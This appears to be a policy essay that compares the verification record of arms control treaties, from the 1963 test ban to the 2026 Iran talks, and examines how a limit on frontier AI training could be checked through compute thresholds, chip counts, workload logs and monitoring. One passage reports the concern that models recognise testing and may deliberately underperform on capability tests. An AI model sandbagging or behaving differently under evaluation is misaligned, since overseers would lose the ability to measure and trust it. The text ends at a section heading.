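| Benefits for Iran | Some frozen funds, limited sanctions relief | End of blockade, oil waivers, frozen funds | End of blockade, some frozen funds |
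| Outcome | Full agreement after twenty months | Fighting resumed within weeks | Not agreed |

The Qatari draft would reward Iran for access it must already give under the NPT, and other governments might notice. But demanding that access as a legal duty has not worked since June 2025, and negotiators can hardly set a limit on Iran's uranium before anyone has found it. In early December, Iran was still studying the draft and the White House had not responded. *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026) reports that no direct talks were planned, mainly because Iran insisted on preconditions.

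## What the treaties show about order, and why

In the Iranian deals, as in the earlier treaties, governments settled different parts of verification at different times. The table compares those times with the date of signature, or with the date of agreement for unsigned deals.

| Agreement | Methods | Terms | Operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Mostly ready, except underground | None | National monitoring, before and after | In force within months; underground tests continued |
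| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly ready, from earlier IAEA work | Duty at signature, detailed rules in 1971 | After | Nearly all non-nuclear parties accepted safeguards |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Joint study in 1992–93 | None | None | In force; the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Ready | At signature | Satellites, before and after | Launchers frozen, warheads increased |
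| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Reliable yield measurement only in the 1980s | At signature, replaced in 1990 | After 1990 | In force after sixteen years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Mostly ready | At signature, clarified before ratification | From 1988 | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Ready, with trials in 1990 | At signature | After | Ran its full term |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ready, with trial inspections | At signature, some details years later | From 1997 | Thousands of routine inspections |
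| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Mostly ready | At signature | Monitoring only | Not in force |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Ready, from START I | None of its own | START I inspections until 2009 | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Ready | At signature | 2011 to 2020 | Expired in 2026 |
| Iran, interim plan, 2013 | Ready | At agreement | Within weeks | Led to a full agreement |
| Iran, full agreement, 2015 | Ready | At agreement | Before the main benefits | United States withdrew in 2018 |
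| Iran, memorandum, June 2026 | Ready | None on access | None | Collapsed within weeks |
| Fissile material cut-off | Studied since 1995 | Never negotiated | None | No treaty |

In most of these cases, researchers had workable verification methods before governments signed. Verification itself usually began after signing, except for monitoring by satellites and distant sensors. The agreements differ most in when governments settled the verification terms.

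The dates do not show a simple rule about verification terms either. Nine of the agreements had them from the start, but one took sixteen years to enter into force, another never has, and the United States withdrew from a third. The Limited Test Ban and the Moscow Treaty had no verification terms of their own and did roughly what their signatories wanted. The reasons governments find these terms so hard to agree on help explain why they matter in some cases and not in others.

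### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms when doing so would save both sides the expense of an arms race. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a government that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would discover cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

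Their explanation is that access also reveals information useful in a war. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal (the security requirement). Agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most the host can safely allow.

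In the formal version, country A watches country B, which can try to arm in secret at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, A detects it with probability τ. B keeps its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here S is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race, W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what B gets when A punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most that B can lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B gains by trying to cheat. More monitoring raises τ, which increases the left side. If monitoring revealed only cheating, A and B could always reach a deal by raising τ enough to offset the temptation to cheat. The security requirement is a separate condition that limits how high τ can go.

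Coe and Vaynman argue that a country with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power more. The INF Treaty's ban was nonetheless easier to check than a cap would have been. A ban makes a violation easier to recognise, but it may also make an undetected one more dangerous. That danger was modest under the INF Treaty because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

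### The evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their account on three groups of negotiations, including those with Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or the security service that both hid weapons work and guarded him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

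Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide from spies. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. France wanted inspections to keep Germany in check, but Britain resisted because inspectors would discover how small its own military stocks had become, which the minister responsible for the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried partly that France might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. Inspections can therefore harm the inspected country even when a friendly country learns the secret.

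In the INF talks, negotiators replaced the early American demand for inspections at any time and place with narrower ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with real danger. According to Coe and Vaynman, arguments over inspection delayed the treaty even after the two sides had settled what to limit. This is good evidence that the inspection terms were part of the bargain, because negotiators would hardly have delayed an agreed limit over an administrative detail.

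Arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but we can't infer from this figure how much of the spending a better inspection system could have prevented. The INF case is also ambiguous. The new inspections were less risky, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, and a leadership that wanted better relations with Washington might have changed its mind anyway.

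### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), ask why the conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they compare technologies on two features. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian versions, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much information unrelated to the deal inspectors would see.

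| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical weapons: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: almost no limits, none with inspections |

This helps explain why nuclear inspectors were more acceptable than biological ones. A nuclear plant can serve civilian or military purposes, so inspectors have to go inside to tell which, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials in 1967 feared industrial espionage but did not mention wider military risks. Biotechnology is just as hard to identify as civilian or military, and it is part of many more industries.

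A technology can become harder to limit over time, as happened with satellites. In 1978 and 1979, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough about American space systems to create "an unacceptable risk".

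Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, including those where negotiations had failed. They divided these into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They report strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, neutral results in five and contrary evidence in none. They scored the episodes themselves against written criteria, sometimes generously. For example, their theory predicted no agreement on biological weapons after 1953, yet they count the 1972 convention as moderate support because it has no verification. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although their results list no attempt to limit the vehicles.

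The two papers also disagree about why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded eight years later, although Vaynman is an author of both. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets, because the military had moved them from open launch pads into silos. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

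Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be as hard to limit as satellites and cyber weapons.

### A worked example

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a government gains 4 from cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings an average gain of 4(1 − p) − 6p, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. In general, *p* must be at least G/(G + P) to remove the average gain from cheating, where G is the gain from undetected cheating and P is the loss from being caught.

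Now suppose two governments can choose any level of monitoring *m* between 0 and 1. The chance of detection equals *m*, and the host's loss from exposed secrets is 10*m*². The loss rises slowly at first, because inspectors can begin with the least sensitive sites, and then faster. At the required level of 0.4, it is 10 × 0.4², or 1.6.

If the limit is worth 2 to each side, they can accept monitoring until 10m² reaches 2, at *m* of about 0.45. A deal is then possible at any level from 0.4 to 0.45. If the limit is worth only 1.5, the most they can accept is about 0.39, and no level is both strong enough and safe enough. The limit might be the same in both cases, say 200 missiles each, so the governments could agree on that number and still not know whether they had a deal.

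Several changes could rescue the deal that is worth 1.5:

| Change | Detection needed | Exposure cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.60 | No |
| Better methods halve the exposure | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A cheat who is caught loses 8 instead of 6 | 0.33 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Satellites alone detect 40% of cheating | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |

Research on verification methods can therefore help by making them detect more or reveal less. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. Stronger penalties can also make up for weaker monitoring, which is one reason to discuss enforcement in the same talks.

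The example also suggests when governments can safely sign first. If the limit were worth 8 to each side, both could accept any level of monitoring up to about 0.89, so they could sign and be fairly confident of later finding a number of inspections that suited both. When the limit is worth 2, the acceptable range is so narrow that signing first is risky.

Real governments do not know these numbers. Each has only a rough idea of how much inspections would burden the other, and a host that dislikes inspectors has a reason to exaggerate. Negotiating the terms is one of the few ways to find out, because a government that rejects twenty visits but accepts ten has revealed something about how burdensome it finds them. The example also treats the penalty for cheating as fixed, but part of that penalty is usually losing the deal, so a more valuable deal would also be easier to protect.

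### Scoring 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, measures how thorough the verification is in 31 agreements and looks for patterns. The work was done at a research event in April 2026, using a database from Uppsala University. Each agreement gets a score from 0 to 100 based on six features: the number of checking mechanisms, how far inspectors can go, whether they are independent of the parties, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access count most.

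START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, the INF Treaty at 53.74 and the 2015 Iran agreement at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues judge that the political conditions of the negotiations explained these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did. They think American and Soviet negotiators obtained strong verification because each side was equally able and willing to demand it.

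The four highest-scoring agreements all had detailed verification terms from the start. This fits the view that governments get more thorough verification if they negotiate it together with the limit, but the result was almost guaranteed because the score gives credit for such terms. The score also does not measure whether the parties complied.

The event lasted two days, and the team chose the weights itself, though its online tool lets users change them. Two decimal places make the results look more precise than they are. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, scores 17.35, slightly less than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it allows observers to inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. The 40-point gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably remain under different weights, but the two-point gap between START I and New START might not.

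### Negotiations that left no treaty

A bigger problem is that governments concluded all 31 of these agreements. Talks that fail usually leave no treaty to score. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a larger study of the same database by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, has the same problem. It classified 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments do sign agreements they cannot check, but the figure does not show how many other agreements they failed to reach because one side insisted on checks.

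An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose governments insist on settling verification terms before signature in ten negotiations and are willing to wait in another ten. Of the first ten, six fail and four produce treaties with working inspections. Of the second ten, nine produce treaties, three of which later acquire inspections. Someone who studied only the signed treaties would conclude that early terms work every time and late terms a third of the time. Counting the failed negotiations as well gives success rates of 40% for early terms and 30% for late terms.

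A list of treaties would include the failed 1958–1963 talks on a comprehensive test ban only as the Limited Test Ban, which would look like a quick success without inspectors. It would leave out the fissile material talks.

Vaynman and Volpe partly avoid this problem by including failed negotiations, but they can't include talks that nobody considered starting. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) points out that the question of why adversaries negotiate at all comes before the question of how to make an agreement enforceable.

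Governments also choose the order. If they tend to postpone verification terms when the subject is especially difficult, as it was with biological weapons, postponement will look worse than it is. The treaties whose negotiators postponed those terms might have done no better, or might not exist, if the negotiators had insisted on settling everything first.

### When deferral worked

Postponing verification decisions caused the least trouble when governments left only details open, as in the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors already had the right to enter sites.

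The NPT left much more about verification unsettled when it was signed, but its parties had accepted a duty to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union were exempt, so this duty hardly affected the two most powerful negotiators. West Germany and Japan waited to ratify until they knew the inspection rules, so for them the terms were settled after signature but before the treaty became binding on them. The NPT is therefore less of an exception than it appears from its signature date.

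Governments could also do without verification terms when they had little need for them, as when the United States decided to give up biological weapons and, later, to reduce its warheads regardless of what the other side did.

Under the 2013 interim plan with Iran, the powers could safely leave hard questions for later because daily inspections and the remaining sanctions protected them if the talks failed. The June 2026 memorandum provided neither protection.

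The Threshold Test Ban had terms at signature, but deferral still hurt it, because the parties put off exchanging essential data until ratification.

### The case against a rule

These cases may not support any rule about order. Governments finished the INF Treaty, START I, the chemical convention and the comprehensive test ban between 1987 and 1996, and all four had detailed terms at signature. In the wider database, Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The Cold War was ending, and Moscow had become willing to admit inspectors. Those conditions could have produced both detailed terms and successful treaties even if the order of negotiation made no difference.

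The fifteen cases in the table are also related, so they provide less evidence than fifteen independent cases would. The United States took part in every one and Moscow in all but one. New START drew on START I, which had drawn on the INF Treaty. In effect, the table mostly describes one long relationship between two countries, and another pair of rivals might behave differently.

Some historians and analysts explain arms control mainly by what governments wanted from it. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This fits the NPT, in which they imposed inspections on others and exempted themselves. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. A government that seeks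 advantage may demand inspections because it expects the other side to refuse. In that case, better terms would not produce a treaty.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the status quo and its rivals want to overturn it. This is hard to reconcile with the thousands of missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, unless today's rivals are very different from Gorbachev. But even a much milder version of the argument would make the order of negotiation a secondary question because, as War on the Rocks notes, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

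Coe and Vaynman's mechanism is better supported than any pattern in the table because the evidence for it does not depend on counting treaties. British ministers discussed the mechanism in the 1930s. In 1951 a CIA report on disarmament proposals recommended limiting inspections because more thorough ones, though they would make Soviet concealment harder, would also reveal more American secrets. These officials were deciding whether to accept an arms limit, and their decision depended on what inspectors would be allowed to see.

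## What a limit on frontier AI must specify before it can be verified

British ministers who worried about inspections in the 1930s knew that inspectors would be counting soldiers and aircraft. Frontier AI has no equally obvious unit to count, so governments that wanted to slow its development would first have to choose what to limit. That choice would largely determine what inspectors needed to see. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in nuclear verification, and they are likely to be at least as troublesome for AI.

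Most proposals for limiting frontier AI start with inputs that inspectors can count, because these are much easier to measure than AI itself. Critics of such limits include NIPP, an American defence think tank, which argues that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control doesn't fit a general-purpose technology. NIPP also argues that countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, but these include the inputs that most proposals start with.

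### Four things a treaty could limit

Negotiators could limit the computing power used to train a model, the number of AI chips in a country, the use of AI systems for AI research, or the abilities of finished models. Analysts usually measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and call a limit in these units a compute threshold. The rules in this table are invented examples.

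| Limit on | Example of a rule | What a verifier would observe | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Number of chips, hours of use, network traffic, samples of the work | How a company trains its models; other work on the same chips |
| Chip stocks | No more than two million advanced AI chips per country | Factory output, sales records, chips in place | Where a country's computing power is, and how fast it could mobilise it |
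| AI-run research | No use of AI systems to improve frontier models | Code, experiment records, what people and programs ask models to do | Unpublished ideas and research plans |
| Measured capability | No model above an agreed score on a test of research skill | The model's answers to test questions | The model's strengths and weaknesses, and possibly the model itself |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three firms make the memory those processors need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much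 of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

A list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider such a list less sensitive than information about how the chips are used, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. However, a cap on chips is a poor guide to the pace of AI development, because a country could use all its chips to serve customers or all of them to train new models.

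A limit on AI-run research would come closest to the concern in the July 2026 letter, but it is probably the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers created around half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers often use as a unit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But developers often need much larger experiments to confirm that an idea works at scale, and those are easier to notice. Scher lists 28 possible ways of checking research limits and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective against secret projects.

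In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that capabilities research is hard to define precisely and that their basic method could not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, although they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. The scheme also relies partly on executives' fear of legal penalties for false reports, and that fear would reassure a foreign government much less than a domestic regulator.

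A limit on test scores would directly target capability, which is what governments care about, but it would be hard to verify. Scher argues that test results can only show a need for further investigation, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and nobody can yet establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A low score might come from a weak model or from a strong one that underperformed. Inspectors would also be limited to testing models they knew about, after developers had trained them.

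### When a training run exceeds the limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One party declares a run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, a figure known as utilisation. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

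100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

and the run complies with the treaty. But suppose the other party knows only that the site has between 100,000 and 120,000 chips, and that utilisation was between 30% and 50%. The total could then be anything from 2.3 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run might be 42% below the limit or 17% above it, and the verifier could not say which.

More precise information might settle the matter, depending on what the verifier finds:

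| What the verifier establishes | Possible total (× 10²⁶ FLOP) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2.3–4.7 | Unclear |
| Exactly 100,000 chips | 2.3–3.9 | Yes |
| Exactly 120,000 chips | 2.8–4.7 | Unclear |
| Exactly 40% utilisation | 3.1–3.7 | Yes |
| Exactly 45% utilisation | 3.5–4.2 | Unclear |

Inspectors could count the chips in a few visits, but to measure utilisation they would need to monitor the site for the whole 90 days. The treaty would therefore have to give them the right to do one or the other, because a limit of 4 × 10²⁶ would be hard to verify without it.

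The negotiators could also change the limit to make it easier to verify. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and an AI treaty could similarly treat every chip as running at 50% utilisation, whatever its actual rate. Each chip would then count for about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the limit would become about 9.3 million chip-days. The declared run of 100,000 chips for 90 days would use nine million chip-days and comply, while 120,000 chips for the same period would use 10.8 million and exceed the limit. Inspectors would need to count only chips and days. But a company with inefficient software would lose part of its allowance, and one that achieved 60% utilisation could train a larger model than the negotiators intended.

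Some proposals limit processing speed, which avoids the need to measure utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten found two, one that would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second and the other above 10²⁰. The 100,000-chip site in the example could reach exactly 10²⁰.

The treaty would have to settle several other definitions. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the treaty must state how to count each kind. It must also say when a training run begins and ends, and whether later training of the same model counts towards the total. If three companies each do a third of the work, each could be below the threshold even though the resulting model is above it. If the treaty adds their work together, inspectors must know what the companies share with one another, which is more than they would need to know about any single site.

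### How low a threshold inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four specify thresholds above which they would ban training, and these range from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷. The lowest comes from the draft agreement on preventing the premature creation of superintelligence. Using the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation as before, the difference looks like this:

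| Threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it with 100,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 290 days | 320,000 |

The last column roughly shows how small a secret site inspectors would have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can usually detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s that nobody is trying to hide. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and usually has distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. If a government concealed a site, other countries could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

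A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be stricter than one of 10²⁷ but much harder to verify. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. But a government could also use fewer chips for longer, and with 10,000 chips it could reach about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

Existing laws offer little guidance on this problem because they do not require regulators to solve it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that this law, like a US order that President Trump revoked in 2025, relies on companies to report their own figures.

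### Methods for checking a data centre

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work is what the owner claims and checking that no large-scale work is undeclared. A government that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever way the verifier was less likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the government would use a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be about 30%.

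At declared sites, inspectors would first count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits. Future chips might report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, but they would need better protection against tampering.

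The owner would then keep logs of what the chips did. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the logs show that 200 million of these went to permitted work, the remaining 16 million could produce only about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, far below the limit. The verifier can therefore leave some hours unexplained, as long as they are too few for a violation.

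This works only if the logs are true, so the verifier would re-run random samples of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false and re-running always exposed a false one, 300 samples would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The re-runs would need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the samples, which would include a company's code, data and perhaps its models. AI programs can also give different results when re-run, so the verifier would have to distinguish harmless variation from a false log.

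Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could provide a further check because the chips in a large training run must exchange huge amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Power meters are simpler but less informative. Ansari notes that they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that combines power and network data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

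| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Available now, given access |
| Workload logs | Cloud companies already keep billing records; independent confirmation is not ready |
| Re-running samples | Pilot projects; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Pilot projects |
| Power monitoring | Available now for rough estimates |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |
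| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now; effectiveness uncertain |

The main studies largely agree that the technical methods for verification are mostly not ready. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, but that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of research, although engineers might design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could not verify rules on computation in data centres if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that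 armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.

This agreement offers limited reassurance because the studies' authors overlap. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report as well as his own. The estimates also date from 2024 and 2025, before anyone had much experience with working systems.

Two pilot projects may provide some evidence of how well verification works. The British engineering firm Amodo is testing network taps and re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Lucid Computing, an American start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more credible than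 a company's own tests. Amodo's account describes the equipment but gives no results, and a rack is tiny compared with a site of 100,000 chips. Neither company's method would find a hidden data centre, as Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) points out.

One of the claims Amodo wants to make checkable is that chips are only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this easier to verify than a FLOP limit on training. As with the INF Treaty's ban on missiles, any forbidden training that inspectors found would be a violation, so they would not need to calculate its size. But governments that want to slow AI development without stopping it would have to accept a much stricter limit than they want. Lui warns against relying mainly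 on this approach.

### Better monitoring and greater exposure

It seems natural to expect that better technology will make an agreement easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that an improvement in one part of verification can make another part worse. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China do not cap AI development at all, and only promise to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Even this could run into a circular problem:

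1. A government worries about what monitoring will reveal, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. To meet that standard, inspectors need more access, and the first government has more to worry about.

AI makes this worse because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. In the worked example, minute-by-minute power readings might narrow the estimate of utilisation enough to show that the run complied, but they could also show when experiments failed and how reliably the site ran at full power. The other side could store the readings and analyse them years later with better AI, so the host would have to guess what they might reveal.

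This argument extends Coe and Vaynman's account of the conflict between assurance and exposure. No country has yet monitored a rival's data centres under a treaty, so there is no direct evidence of how strong the effect would be for AI. Monitoring the factory gates at Votkinsk revealed few secrets, which gives some reason to think that negotiators could limit the exposure. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability". Monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that this could work against a determined state.

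Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think access can often substitute for missing technology. If chips cannot securely report their location, inspectors can visit and count them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a cruder fallback, in which the owner switches off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors check that they stay off. Governments could apply such measures without waiting for years of research.

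This is a good answer to the complaint that the technology isn't ready, but a weaker one to Daley, because governments may refuse to give the access it requires. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders have strong political will to prevent major risks from AI. If leaders were frightened enough, they might accept inspectors in their most valuable data centres and leave some chips switched off. Governments that only wanted some warning of each other's progress probably would not, so they would need less intrusive methods, which are still in development.

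### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A compute threshold could stop limiting capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A company could then comply with the limit and still build the kind of model the treaty was supposed to prevent. SALT I's limit on launchers weakened in a similar way when missiles began to carry several warheads.

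Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when governments sign the treaty, and that better algorithms halve this figure every year, a rate invented for illustration. After two years the capability would require 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would have to fall by three quarters to have the same effect. Verification would also become harder, because a secret project would need fewer chips. To reach the capability in 90 days, it would need about 129,000 chips at signing, about 32,000 two years later, and fewer than 10,000 a little under four years after signing. Hidden sites that small are difficult to find. A slower halving rate would only delay the problem.

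Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold like the EU's 10²⁵ applies to a growing number of models. Some experts have recommended raising it to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the most powerful ones. But developers also need less computing power over time to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Negotiators can't decide whether to raise or lower it unless they have agreed on what it is for.

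An agreement can weaken even if its threshold remains suitable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted development would advance faster the later it did so. In the paper's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. The leader would then have less than half as long to notice and respond, and would need closer monitoring to deter cheating.

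In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving its cost would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and they include only the resources spent on monitoring. Including the harm to security from exposed secrets would probably make the agreement fail sooner.

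Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a particular capability indefinitely. They think governments could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while preparing defences, and should reassess thresholds periodically. Slower chip production could give governments more time, but at considerable cost. Governments might also have to change what the treaty limits. Daley notes that some models become more capable when they use more computing power on each answer, without a new training run, and a limit on training compute would not cover this.

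Governments therefore cannot settle the threshold permanently before signature, but they can agree on how to revise it. The treaty could set dates for reviews, name the experts who would propose a new figure and specify the vote needed to adopt it. It should also specify what happens if the parties disagree. If the old threshold stays in force by default, a country that benefits from better algorithms can block any change. That country would have to persuade the others if the threshold instead fell automatically by an agreed percentage each year unless the parties voted otherwise.

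Lowering the threshold would also expand inspections. If the parties cut it from 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to monitor data centres a quarter of the size, including many that were exempt when the treaty was signed. A government that had agreed to open ten sites might then have to open fifty, including some that do military work, and it would want to know this before signing.

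## Proposals for ordering an AI pacing deal

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong. Their officials are still far from discussing how many data centres to open to inspectors. Several writers have proposed ways to move from that agreement to an actual limit, and they disagree mainly about what should come first.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

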